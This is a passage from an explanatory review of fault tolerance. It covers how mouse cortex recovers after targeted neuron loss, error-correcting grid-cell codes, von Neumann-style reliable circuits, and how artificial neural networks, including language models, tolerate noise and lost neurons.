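The 34 neurons were about 3% of those the researchers imaged. Only about one neuron in eight responded to sounds, so the laser killed roughly a quarter of the responsive neurons in the imaged layers, and these were the ones that responded most strongly. The map stayed intact in mice that lost just as many unresponsive neurons, so the laser itself didn't cause the disruption.

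The disturbance in the map also reflected changes in the surviving neurons. Noda and colleagues excluded the killed neurons from the analysis on every day, including the days before they died, and excluded comparable neurons in the other groups, so the map they measured came only from survivors. A day after the injury, the survivors responded less consistently to repeats of the same sound, and strongly responding neurons responded to a narrower range of sounds.

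#### New members instead of old ones

The circuit recovered with a partly different set of responsive neurons rather than by returning to its old state. The survivors' tuning remained narrow, and many neurons that had responded to sounds before the injury stopped doing so. Neurons that had been unresponsive on day 5 replaced them, and the total share of responsive neurons didn't change. Over the following days these replacements responded more and more strongly, and their tuning was more likely than usual to resemble that of the strongest neurons before the injury.

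Pairs of neurons with very similar tuning also became more common, and their number roughly tripled among the strongest responders. This seems to have been important for the recovery. In their analysis, the researchers shuffled neurons between imaged areas and mice, which kept each neuron's tuning but broke up the local groups. The shuffled data still showed the disturbance but not the recovery.

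Noda and colleagues rejected the idea that ordinary drift gradually dilutes the damage, because the changes were specific to the injury. Excitatory neurons responded more strongly after the loss of responsive cells but not after the loss of unresponsive ones, and the increase occurred mostly within about 200 micrometres of a dead cell. Drift also sped up after the injury and stayed faster until the end of the experiment, long after the map had recovered.

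They compare the process to how the body regulates its temperature, changing many things to hold one quantity steady. They acknowledge that the comparison is incomplete. Regulating temperature requires something that measures it and compares it with a target, and nobody knows what in the cortex could measure the similarities between sounds.

#### The role of inhibition

The disturbance lasted longer when the researchers killed inhibitory neurons, even though some of those neurons didn't respond to sounds. The researchers had to include these unresponsive neurons to kill as many as in the other groups, because inhibitory neurons make up only about a tenth of the neurons in the area. The surviving neurons' average tuning hardly changed, but their responses to repeats of the same sound remained less consistent. The exact recovery time is uncertain because this group had only six mice.

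Inhibition may also control whether unresponsive neurons begin to respond. Noda and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons already receive suitable input but that inhibition keeps them silent. After responsive cells were lost, inhibitory neurons in the area responded more weakly for several days, which could have allowed the silent neurons to start responding.

Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015), in *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, saw a related change after removing one eye from adult mice, which deprived part of the visual cortex of its input but left its neurons alive. Activity fell within a day and recovered over two to three days. By then, 48% of the previously active excitatory neurons were silent, compared with 32% in control mice over the same period. Excitatory cells had lost some of their inhibitory synapses, and the balance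 between excitation and inhibition had shifted towards excitation before activity recovered.

Unlike in the auditory cortex, previously silent cells played almost no part in this recovery, with only 3% becoming active, about the same as in control mice. The recovered activity was also unrelated to vision, because it was just as common in the dark and didn't follow the images on the screen. Barnes and colleagues therefore measured a return of activity but not of information. The auditory experiment is better evidence that a circuit can restore what its activity represents.

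#### Was the compensation immediate?

These results only partly fit the theory of instant compensation. Barrett and colleagues' visual model predicts that a network will recruit neurons that previously contributed little or nothing, and Noda and colleagues found this in mice. In the model these neurons take over at once, but in the mice the average strongest response was unchanged a day after the injury and grew only later. The model also compensates for the loss of inhibitory neurons as easily as for the loss of excitatory ones.

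The experiment didn't test the model directly. The model protects a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, and that sum can stay correct even as the surviving neurons shift their tuning and disturb the map of similarities. The first imaging session was also about a day after the injury, too late to show what happened in the first seconds. Still, less consistent responses and a recovery over several days suggest that any instant compensation was incomplete. The mice only listened passively, so it isn't known whether they heard the sounds differently while the map was disturbed.

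### Gradual loss and the tipping point

Ageing and brain diseases usually kill neurons over years. Noda and colleagues note that thinking holds up remarkably well in healthy ageing, and even in advanced stages of neurodegenerative disease before diagnosis, until it reaches a tipping point. Barrett and colleagues write that Alzheimer's disease can go unnoticed for years and that the vast majority of strokes are "silent", with no obvious symptoms.

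Compensation could explain both the long quiet period and its sudden end. Suppose 100 neurons with equal weights share a task, and each normally fires at 40 spikes per second but can reach 80.

| Neurons lost | Survivors' firing rate | Readout with compensation | Readout without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 53 | 100% | 75% |
| 50 | 80 | 100% | 50% |
| 60 | 80 | 80% | 40% |
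| 75 | 80 | 50% | 25% |

The first 50 deaths have no effect on the readout. After that, each death reduces the signal by 2% of its original strength, twice as much as in a network that never compensated. The number of deaths the network can compensate for depends on how far above their normal rate the neurons can fire. If they had normally fired at 60 spikes per second, the signal would start to fall after 25 deaths instead of 50. Two people who had lost the same number of neurons could therefore have very different symptoms.

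Barrett and colleagues speculate that symptoms of diseases such as Alzheimer's appear when the affected circuit crosses its recovery boundary, and that damage without symptoms brings the brain closer to it. But their figures of 40–50% and 70–80% come from a simulated network of 32 neurons, so they don't show how many neurons a person can lose. Noda and colleagues propose that recruiting unresponsive neurons helps to maintain function during ageing and early disease, but they killed neurons only once, in young mice, and give no figure for how much loss would prevent recovery. If each recovery uses up some of the cells available as replacements, a circuit that recovers from the loss of 34 neurons in three days might not recover from repeated losses of that size.

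The pattern of damage probably matters as much as the amount. In the simulations described in *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions*, removing brain regions at random had no effect on overall measures of the network connecting them until a very large proportion had gone, but targeted removal did more harm. A disease that spreads along connections or attacks one type of cell would not behave like random loss.

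It is also unclear which changes in activity would postpone the tipping point. *Altering neuronal excitability to preserve network connectivity* compared several in a computer model of Alzheimer's disease. Stimulating excitatory neurons helped keep the network hard to break apart, but so did inhibiting the whole network. Resistance to breaking apart is a measure of how regions connect, and a network could score well on it even if its neurons no longer represented anything useful.

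Behaviour is a poor guide to how close the tipping point is, because in the simple calculation above it stays normal until the reserve is gone. The surviving neurons' firing rates would rise much earlier. Barrett and colleagues also predict that the balance between excitation and inhibition breaks down at the tipping point, but nobody had tested this experimentally when they published the model.

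## Error-correcting codes in grid cells and the theory of reliable networks

The brain circuits in the previous section need an incoming signal, an intact copy or several days of reorganisation to recover, but an error-correcting code can restore a message from the damaged version alone. The strongest candidate for such a code in the brain is the activity of grid cells, which help animals keep track of their position.

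### How grid cells represent position

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, which exchanges signals with the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. The cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module share the same spacing and orientation, but each has its own offset. A module therefore represents where the animal is within one repeat of the pattern, but not which repeat it is in. *Optimal configurations of spatial scale for grid cell firing* (Towse, Barry and colleagues, 2014) reports that spacings in rats range from about 25 cm to 5 m, and that researchers have found at most five or six modules in that range, so a rat may have 5 to 10 in total.

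On a straight track, a module with spacing λ represents the position *x* by its phase, which is the remainder after dividing *x* by λ, as a fraction of λ:

φ = (*x* mod λ) / λ

With a spacing of 50 cm, the positions 20, 70 and 120 cm all have the phase 0.4. A second module with a spacing of 70 cm gives these positions three different phases, and the combination of phases from both modules repeats only every 350 cm. *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) showed that the range of positions the modules can distinguish grows exponentially with the number of modules. *From A to Z* adds that, under certain assumptions, this range is greatest when the spacings have no common factor.

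Noise shortens this range, because two places can be confused when their phases are nearly the same. Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018), in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, calculated that two modules work best when the ratio of their spacings is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Even then, if each phase can be wrong by 5% of a cycle, the code is unambiguous over only about 5.6 times the smaller spacing. A slightly different ratio can be much worse. With a realistic number of modules, the range is far larger and the exact spacings hardly matter, so the brain wouldn't need to tune them precisely.

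Animals may not use the whole range. Vágó and Ujfalussy contrast this scheme with a nested code, in which the module with the largest spacing covers the entire environment and the others only add detail, as a clock's minute hand adds detail to the hour hand. A nested code that uses all its capacity for detail cannot correct errors.

### What correction costs

A small example shows how spare range makes correction possible. Four modules have spacings of 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions along a numbered track. Dividing 8 by each spacing leaves the remainders (2, 3, 1, 8), which are the pattern for position 8. Together, the modules can distinguish 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 1,155 positions before the patterns repeat.

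Now suppose a fault changes the third entry from 1 to 5, which gives (2, 3, 5, 8). If the animal can only be at positions 0 to 14, no position has this pattern, so it must contain an error. Position 8 matches three of the four entries. The next best match is position 5, whose pattern (2, 0, 5, 5) matches two. Choosing the best match gives the right position and shows that the third entry should have been 1.

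The same method corrects any single wrong entry at any of these 15 positions. Two positions with two remainders in common are at least 3 × 5 = 15 apart, so within this range two patterns share at most one entry and differ in at least three. With more positions, two patterns can share more than one entry.

| Possible positions | Entries in which any two patterns differ | How (2, 3, 5, 8) reads |
|---|---|---|
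| 0 to 14 | At least 3 | 8 |
| 0 to 104 | At least 2 | 8 or 68, with a clear sign of an error |
| 0 to 1,154 | At least 1 | 173, with no sign of an error |

The same four modules can thus represent 1,155 positions with no error correction, or correct one fault if they use only 15 of those positions and leave the rest unused.

When correction fails, even the smallest fault in one module can move the estimated position across the track, whereas a fault in a code where each neuron prefers one place tends to shift the estimate only slightly. For example, if the third entry is too large by 1, the pattern (2, 3, 2, 8) reads as position 338 in the full range.

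A dead neuron is easier to deal with than a wrong entry. With one neuron for each possible remainder, the four modules need only 26 neurons. If the neuron for remainder 1 in the third module dies, that module falls silent at position 8. A healthy module always has one active neuron, so the silence shows that the entry is missing (an erasure). Any two of the other three entries are enough to identify a position from 0 to 14. Real modules probably have thousands of cells with overlapping tuning, so one death would barely change the phase.

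### The advantage over averaging

In a more ordinary population code, each neuron has one preferred place and the readout averages over many noisy neurons. If their noise is independent, *N* neurons reduce the error from σ to σ/√*N*, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many neurons. Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011), in *Supporting Information*, compared this code with a grid code with the same number of neurons and the same range. They calculated that the grid code's advantage grows exponentially with the number of modules.

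Part of the advantage comes from the short spacings. If a network can hold its phase to within 5% of a cycle, and one cycle has to cover 300 m, the error is 15 m. Using twelve times as many neurons would reduce the error to 4.3 m by averaging, or to 1.25 m if each neuron's tuning also narrowed optimally. In a grid module with a spacing of 50 cm, the same 5% is only 2.5 cm, as long as the other modules identify which repeat of the grid the animal is in.

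Sreenivasan and Fiete describe error correction in grid cells geometrically. The phases of *N* modules are the coordinates of a point in an *N*-dimensional cube. As the animal walks, the point moves in a straight line, leaves through one face of the cube and re-enters through the opposite one, so a long track becomes many parallel strands. Noise along a strand causes a small, undetectable error in position. If noise pushes the point off its strand, the combination of phases is invalid, and a decoder can return the point to the nearest strand. This works as long as the noise is less than half the gap between strands. Encoding a longer range of positions adds strands and narrows the gap. Adding modules widens it, in proportion to √*N* for a given range.

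#### A decoder made of place cells

An error-correcting code needs a decoder to correct errors. Sreenivasan and Fiete propose that the hippocampus decodes grid-cell activity using its place cells, which typically fire in just one place each. In their model, every place cell adds up the activity of the grid cells that match its place. The most active place cell then sends signals back that reset each grid-cell module to the phase for that place.

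They tested the loop in a simulated animal standing still for 36 seconds in an enclosure 3 m across. With nine modules, the loop kept the estimate correct throughout all 100 trials. Without the loop, the grid code drifted by as much as 131 cm, while an ordinary code drifted by about 31 cm. With only five modules, even the corrected grid code did worse than the ordinary code, until the researchers added the assumption that the animal couldn't have moved far since the last estimate.

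The loop between grid cells and place cells tolerated some damage to its wiring. Sreenivasan and Fiete deleted 5% of the connections in each direction and slightly altered the rest. After a simulated walk of 9 m, the typical error was 34 cm, about the same as with intact wiring, whereas an ordinary code was off by about 78 m. Having too few place cells did much more harm. When the cells' preferred places were 50 cm apart, the modules' position signals had become inconsistent with one another before the animal reached the first preferred place, and almost every later estimate was wrong.

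The decoder also weakens the claim of an exponential advantage, because in this model the number of place cells it needs grows in proportion to the range. Sreenivasan and Fiete found that the exponential advantage disappears if the ordinary code gets as many extra neurons as the decoder uses. For a range of 300 m and plausible numbers of cells, the grid code's error is still 40 to 50 times smaller than the ordinary code's. They argue that the comparison is unfair to the grid code, because an ordinary code would also benefit from a separate readout that uses knowledge about where the animal is likely to be.

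Other models do the same job differently. *A binary Hopfield network with 1/log(n) information rate* (Fiete, Schwab and Tran, 2014) uses an attractor network to decode grid cells. In the model from *Place cells dynamically refine grid cell activities to reduce error accumulation* (Fernandez-Leon, Uysal and Ji, 2022), place cells reduce the errors that grid cells accumulate, but the researchers write that the mechanism in real brains is not yet understood.

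### When modules drift apart

The grid code is robust to noise in single neurons but not to noise that affects a whole module. Towse and colleagues simulated eight modules of 100 cells each, with firing that varied randomly around the cells' average rates. The code was highly robust to large errors even on a 500 m track, although the largest grid spacing was only 2.64 m. But accuracy fell dramatically when they added a different small error to the position each module encoded. All the cells in a module then share the same error, so averaging over them doesn't reduce it.

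Errors of this kind are likely whenever an animal can't see where it is and has to work out its position from its own movements. Each module then adds up noisy signals about speed and direction, so small errors accumulate. If all four modules in the example drift forward by one position, (2, 3, 1, 8) becomes (0, 4, 2, 9), which is the correct pattern for the next position, 9. If only one module drifts, the estimate may jump to 338.

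*Velocity coupling of grid cell modules enables stable embedding* (Mosheiff and Burak, 2019) reports a simulation of three grid cell modules tracking a rat's recorded path, with independent noise in each module's movement signal. In almost all of 100 runs, the position decoded from the modules jumped suddenly at least once within 20 seconds.

Connecting the modules prevented the jumps. The paper compares two modules to a pair of meshing gears of different sizes, which can stand at any combination of angles but have to turn together. In the model, each module receives a signal about how fast the others are moving, not about their phases. Tying the phases together would be like fixing the gears so that they always stand at the same angle, and the code would then repeat after a single turn.

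With these connections, none of the 100 runs contained a jump. Jumps still occurred when the noise came from the neurons' own random spikes, but much less often. The connections can't correct a drift that all the modules share, because the modules still agree.

This mechanism prevents mismatches but doesn't correct them. Any combination of phases is stable in the model, so a mismatch that does arise will remain. Sreenivasan and Fiete's loop would remove it by pulling the modules back to a valid combination. But Mosheiff and Burak point out that the loop depends on connections between particular place cells and grid cells, which an animal is unlikely to have when it first enters a new environment. The brain might use both mechanisms.

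Larger spacings may also protect the code against errors. Grid patterns temporarily expand when a rat enters an unfamiliar place. Towse and colleagues suggest that they expand in response to uncertainty, because a 5 cm error is 20% of a cycle at a spacing of 25 cm but only 10% at 50 cm. In their simulations, expansion made the code less sensitive to independent errors but also less precise.

### Rats in the dark

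Testing whether real modules drift apart requires recording many cells from several modules at once. Waaga, Agmon and colleagues (2022), in *Grid-cell modules remain coordinated when neural activity is dissociated*, recorded 842 grid cells in four rats over five sessions, from two or three modules at a time. The rats searched for food in a round arena 1.5 m across, first in complete darkness and then with the lights on. The researchers had washed the arena to remove smells, and because it was round, touching the wall gave the rats little information about their position.

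In the dark, the grid cells stopped tracking the rats' true position accurately, but the modules still agreed with one another. Waaga and colleagues decoded a position from all the cells together and compared it with the position decoded from each module. During the worst periods in the dark, the joint estimate was about 30 cm from the rat. The estimates from individual modules still differed from the joint estimate by only a few centimetres, much as they did when it was accurate. In one session, the differences would have been about 14, 18 and 26 cm if the three modules had been unrelated.

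Because a module's pattern repeats, one of its possible positions is always fairly close to the joint estimate, which could have made uncoordinated modules look coordinated. To check, the researchers shifted each module by a different amount during decoding. The disagreement rose sharply, as it should if the original agreement was real. A second method, which measured how well all the spikes fitted a single continuous path, gave the same result. In one session, applying independent shifts of up to 7 cm to the data from the light was enough to reproduce the slightly poorer fit in the dark. Reproducing the rat's error in the dark took shifts of up to 20 cm, which made the fit far worse than the one observed in the dark.

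#### What the agreement means

These recordings show that something keeps the modules aligned when outside cues are poor, but not that the brain uses the grid code to correct errors. Modules could agree because a decoder resets them, because connections between them prevent drift, or partly because they all receive the same faulty movement signals. Waaga and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities, and they acknowledge that some smells or other cues may have remained. A stronger test would be to push one module out of alignment and see whether it returns to the position the others indicate. Repeating the test with the hippocampus silenced would show whether place cells are responsible.

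Earlier evidence suggests that modules can also act independently. When researchers moved one wall of a familiar enclosure inwards, the patterns of some modules shrank while those of others didn't. Waaga and colleagues note that the modules may have moved at different rates, or they may have moved together inside the enclosure and changed phase only when the rat met a wall.

Agreement between modules also doesn't help with the 30 cm error they share, because a shared error produces a valid pattern for the wrong place. Correcting it takes information from outside the code, since the code can use only the redundancy in a message that has already arrived. An encounter with a wall provides such information by acting as a new measurement of position. In mice, grid cell errors grow with time and distance travelled, and encounters with walls correct them, according to a study summarised in Neuroscience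 News' *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark* (2015).

### Codewords in the retina

The retina may have a looser kind of error-tolerant code. Its output cells, the retinal ganglion cells, produce an enormous number of spike combinations, and random variation makes an exact repeat unlikely even when the eye sees the same thing. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Michael Berry and Gašper Tkačik that activity patterns form clusters, with each cluster serving as a single codeword. In 2016 Jason Prentice and colleagues, including Berry and Tkačik, reported such clusters in recordings of about 150 retinal ganglion cells. When they repeated a visual stimulus, the same cluster reliably appeared.

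If one cell fails to fire but the pattern stays in its cluster, a later area that responds only to the cluster will respond as before. Each cluster would then work like the set of patterns near a codeword in an error-correcting code. But this evidence comes from signals leaving the retina, and a later area might respond to individual cells instead. The recordings also varied because of natural noise, not cell loss, so they don't show how many cells the retina could lose before a pattern shifted to another cluster.

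### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

Grid cells, place cells and the connections between them are all unreliable, so a decoder made of them can add errors. In the 1950s, John von Neumann showed that replicating the components that take majority votes can keep a long computation reliable.

His method, as Zlokapa and colleagues describe it, carries every bit on a bundle of three wires. Several copies of each logic gate process the bundle, and several voters, which can also fail, take majority votes to produce a new bundle. The assembly functions as one gate. The designer can then build a larger assembly that uses these assemblies in place of single gates, and repeat this as often as necessary. Each round triples the size of the bundle.

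Whether this helps depends on how often the original parts fail. Suppose an assembly fails only if at least two of its parts fail, and that it fails with probability 10*p*² when each part fails with probability *p*. The factor of 10 is invented, but it reflects the many pairs of faults that could make the assembly fail.

| Rounds | Wires per bit | Failure rate, starting at 1% | Failure rate, starting at 12% |
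|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.00001 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.000000001 | 0.43 |

The threshold in this example is 10%. Below it, every round improves reliability and the improvement accelerates, but above it the added parts introduce more errors than they remove. William Evans and Nicholas Pippenger found a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 9%, for circuits made entirely of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be combined to build any logic circuit.

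When gates fail at a rate below the threshold, a reliable circuit needs roughly *N* times a power of log(*N*/ε) of them, where *N* is the number of gates a perfect circuit would need and ε is the allowed probability that the whole computation fails. Making the result a million times more reliable therefore multiplies the number of gates by far less than a million. The threshold is the same for circuits of any size, so a longer computation doesn't need more reliable gates.

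#### Why neurons are harder to protect

Zlokapa and colleagues adapted von Neumann's method to artificial neurons whose output sometimes drops to zero, as happens when a synapse fails. Because neurons send numbers rather than bits, they replaced the majority vote with the median, the middle of three values. Computing a median takes four neurons, any of which may fail. This network is reliable only if each neuron fails less than 3.7% of the time, but they consider a failure rate of 50% realistic for synapses.

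A vote among bits removes most errors completely, but averaging neurons' outputs reduces their random variation too slowly to count as fault tolerance in von Neumann's sense.

One remedy is to round each signal to the nearest allowed value before using it. Zlokapa and colleagues compared two simple noisy NAND gates whose signals should be either −1 or 1. A circuit of gates that rounded their inputs could tolerate noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.74, while gates that calculated smoothly with the noisy values could tolerate only about 0.34. Rounding stops small errors from building up, but an error large enough to make a signal round to the wrong value still gets through.

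### A fault-tolerance threshold for neural networks

Zlokapa and colleagues combined rounding with the grid code, which spreads each number over *M* modules. In their design, a group of neurons acts as one reliable neuron. The group receives numbers as phases, combines them, decodes the result to the nearest allowed number, and re-encodes it as a new set of phases. If the decoding is correct, it removes the accumulated noise, and only the noise from the new encoding passes to the next step.

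The decoder gives every allowed number *x* a score, which is highest when its phases match the phases φ that arrive:

score(*x*) = Σⱼ cos 2π(*x*/λⱼ − φⱼ)

Without noise, each module adds 1 to the correct number's score, so the total is *M*. For a wrong number, the matches and mismatches roughly cancel out. Noise lowers the correct score, but that score still grows in proportion to *M*, while the random scores of wrong numbers grow only with √*M*. With enough modules, the correct number almost always wins. To keep the probability of an error down to ε, the network needs about

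*M* ≈ e^(*a*σ²) · (1 + 2σ²) · ln(1/ε)

modules. The constant *a* depends on the number and strength of the neuron's inputs and can't be less than 4π², or about 39.5. With that lowest value, the formula gives these numbers:

| Noise σ | Modules for one error in 1,000 | Modules for one error in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 285 | 570 |
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 400,000 |

Reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of modules needed. But raising the noise from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies that number by about 700, to around 200,000, far more than any animal has. Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that the noise in biological neurons is about 0.5.

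The brain has only about ten modules, but each contains roughly 1,000 to 10,000 grid cells. Zlokapa and colleagues therefore repeated each phase many times and averaged the copies, which divides σ² in the formula by the number of copies. They also applied von Neumann's kind of repetition to the whole design to deal with failed synapses. They simulated a NAND gate with 10 modules and 3,000 copies of each phase, and checked whether its error rate was below Evans and Pippenger's limit of about 9%.

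| Type of fault | Tolerated in the simulation | Estimate for biological neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the output (σ) | Up to about 1.4 | About 0.5 |
| Failure of a synapse | Up to about 70% | About 50% |

The biological estimates lie within the region where computations of any length can be reliable. To reach that region, the simulated network uses 30,000 neurons just to hold the phases of one number. Much of the protection comes from averaging 3,000 copies, which reduces noise of 0.5 to about 0.009 and leaves the grid code to remove the rest.

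The independence of the copies is therefore crucial. In the simulation, every copy has its own random noise. In a rat, the firing patterns of a module's cells shift together, as the recordings in the dark confirm, so averaging over any number of cells would not remove a drift of the whole module. The ten modules would then have to handle that drift without help from averaging. The estimate of 0.5 covers the noise of individual neurons but not shared drift.

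The theorem concerns random faults, but it also has some bearing on permanent damage. In a single computation, a dead synapse has the same effect as one that happens to fail at that moment, so scattered deaths would use up part of the 70%. The theorem does not cover a stroke or tumour that destroys a whole module or all the copies of one phase.

Zlokapa and colleagues write that fault-tolerant computation in the brain remains uncertain without experimental verification. Researchers have observed animals using a code to represent position. The theoretical network also calculates with numbers in a modified version of that code, repeatedly correcting them as it does so. Its success shows that neurons as noisy as the brain's could compute reliably with the right wiring, but not that the brain is wired this way.

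## Protection that training and engineering give artificial networks

The artificial networks in use today rely on training and hardware safeguards rather than correcting modules like those in Zlokapa and colleagues' design. Training makes the networks tolerant of small disturbances and determines how much a wrong number matters to a concept. Engineers also add checks and codes to the hardware that stores and processes the networks' numbers, and the codes repair a wrong number regardless of what it represents.

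### Thresholds against interference

Concepts in superposition add noise, or interference, to one another's scores. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give its typical size as

√(*k*/*d*)

where *k* is the number of active concepts and *d* the number of entries in the vector that stores them. With 20 active concepts and 4,096 entries, the interference is about 0.07, while a concept that is present scores about 1.

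A threshold can remove noise of this size. Two neurons that set negative sums to zero can together compute

max(0, 2*x* − 0.5) − max(0, 2*x* − 1.5)

which turns every score *x* below 0.25 into 0 and every score above 0.75 into 1. A score of 0.07 becomes 0 and a score of 0.93 becomes 1, so the next layer receives clean values. This restores the signal instead of just tolerating the noise.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a layer can greatly reduce interference between concepts with far fewer neurons than concepts. Using two neurons per concept would defeat the purpose of superposition. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their layer of *d* neurons can handle about *d*^1.5 concepts. They alternate these correcting layers with layers that compute something, so half of the network's depth goes to correction. Without the correcting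 layers, the error could grow exponentially with depth.

The proof assumes that concepts are either present or absent, that few are present at once, and that every neuron works. But losing one entry affects a later threshold in much the same way as interference does. If each of the 4,096 entries in the example has the same size in every pattern, losing one changes any score by at most 0.005, far less than the 0.25 that the threshold can tolerate.

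The threshold also affects how many entries a layer needs. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied a layer that must detect every possible pair of concepts, where a pair scores about 2 if both concepts are present and 1 if only one is. For 100,000 concepts with 20 active at a time, their formula requires about 4,200 entries with a threshold of 1.5. Raising the threshold to about 1.6 lowers the requirement to about 2,900, because pairs with only one concept present far outnumber complete pairs, so their noise reaches larger extremes. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large networks.

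Whether training produces such a layer may depend on how it penalises errors. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a small network with fewer neurons than the 100 features it had to process. When training penalised the square of each error, the errors were about as uneven as if the network handled half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When training penalised a higher power of each error, which gives large errors more weight, the network learned all 100 features about equally well.

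### Flat regions in language models

If language models suppress interference, small changes to their internal activity should hardly affect their output. Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) found regions of activity in GPT-2 where this holds, called "activation plateaus". Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues then mapped these regions in other models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). They took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". After the first layer, they replaced the activity for one prompt with a mixture of the activity for both, and gradually shifted the mixture from one to the other.

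The output barely changed at first, then jumped and levelled off again near the output for the second prompt. When the two prompts had similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. Untrained models had almost no flat regions, where the output barely changes, so the architecture alone doesn't create them. Janiak and colleagues noted Gemma as an exception, though a later study found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B.

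The flatness also depends on where the model is in the space of possible activity. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activity built from candidate features lacks the flat regions that surround real activity. A model may therefore lose this protection if a fault pushes it far from its normal states.

#### Restoring a signal or ignoring noise

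A flat output doesn't show whether the later layers removed the disturbance or failed to respond to it. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the process through GPT-2 Large and found that each layer made the flat regions flatter and the jump sharper. Holding the MLP blocks' outputs constant eliminated the flat regions, while holding the attention blocks' outputs constant had little effect.

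In that experiment, disturbed activity ended up closer to the activity for one of the two original prompts, relative to the distance between them. An attractor could produce this result, but so could later layers that move the two prompts' activity apart. Suppose the prompts start 10 units apart and the disturbance is 1 unit. If later layers increase the distance between the prompts to 100 units and leave the disturbance alone, the disturbance shrinks from 10% to 1% of that distance without any correction. The MLP blocks were also least sensitive in the flat regions. A block has to respond to a disturbance to subtract it from the residual stream, so low sensitivity fits ignoring noise better than removing it.

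Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, provide more evidence that disturbances can persist. They disturbed the activity of eight models during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. All eight could identify it, often with perfect accuracy, so later layers can't have erased every trace of the disturbance, though detecting damage doesn't by itself repair it. The disturbances may, however, have been larger than a flat region can absorb.

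The best evidence for something closer to error correction comes from *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026). If each concept has its own threshold, a push towards one concept should have more effect than an equally large push spread over two. The researchers estimated concept directions from matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then pushed the activity in an early layer along these directions and measured how far they could push it before the response near the end of the model crossed a set level.

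They describe the result with an exponent *p*. After allowing for how sensitive the model is to each direction, an even mixture of two directions has to go further than either alone by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/*p*)

If the model responds only to the size of the push, *p* is 2 and the factor is 1. If every concept has a completely separate threshold, *p* is infinite and the factor is 1.41. The median *p* for concept directions in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30, so the mixture had to go about 5% further. The median was 2.02 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired texts, so their mixtures had to go less than 1% further. Concept directions also gave values of *p* above 2 in five other models.

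The preference for concept directions is therefore consistent but small. It may be larger for the models' true concept directions, since the estimated ones are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3–3.4, and it fell to 2.3–2.6 when the researchers used moderately wrong directions. They acknowledge that flat regions could instead reflect general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns unusual activity to the model's normal range. Language models clearly tolerate some noise, but the evidence that they restore concepts is still indirect.

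### Training with missing neurons

Hinton, Srivastava and Krizhevsky (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They switched off a random half of the hidden neurons for each training example to stop networks from memorising their training data, not to prepare them for faults.

If dropout turns off half the neurons during training, the typical sum that the next layer receives would double in normal use, when all of them are active. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original method scaled the outputs down in normal use, while standard software now scales the surviving neurons up during training. But nothing scales up the survivors when neurons fail in use, so if half of them die, the sum falls by about half. A readout that only ranks concepts might still give the right answer, but a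 later neuron with a fixed threshold might no longer fire.

#### How far the tolerance extends

Dropout doesn't necessarily protect a network against more damage than it experienced in training. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* argues that a network can adapt to dropout by making only as many copies of each piece of information as it needs. For example, if a network keeps three copies, each in a different neuron, and training switches off 10% of neurons at random, all three copies are lost in one case in 1,000. If half of the neurons are later removed at random, all three are lost in one case in eight.

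In one experiment, networks learned to classify handwritten digits with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, the share of neurons randomly switched off during training. Networks that had to memorise random labels tolerated losing up to about the same share of neurons as in training, and beyond that their accuracy dropped quickly. Networks trained on correct labels tolerated much larger losses, and did so about equally well at all three dropout levels. Learning the real structure of the digits apparently protected them more than a higher dropout rate did.

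The benefit can be large when the missing parts are inputs. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) describes a network that detects events from eight sensor channels. Its performance is scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Channels lost | Ordinary training | Training with random channel losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.741 | 0.982 |
| 7 | 0.543 | 0.586 |

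The network learned during training to use whichever channels remained, and this did not measurably reduce its performance when all eight worked. A single remaining channel carried too little information for training to make much difference.

Protection can also be limited to one layer. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) applied 50% dropout to the fifth layer of an image network. Losing single units in that layer then did much less harm to recognition of any one class, but losing units in the fourth layer did more harm than it did without dropout. The network's overall accuracy was also two percentage points lower.

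#### Spreading a computation without dropout

Width alone can make a network much more tolerant of losing neurons. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) removed half of the neurons from every layer of small image classifiers. The harm shrank rapidly as the networks became wider. At the largest width, 12,800 neurons, classification error rose by 0.35% to 3.6%, depending on the network and task.

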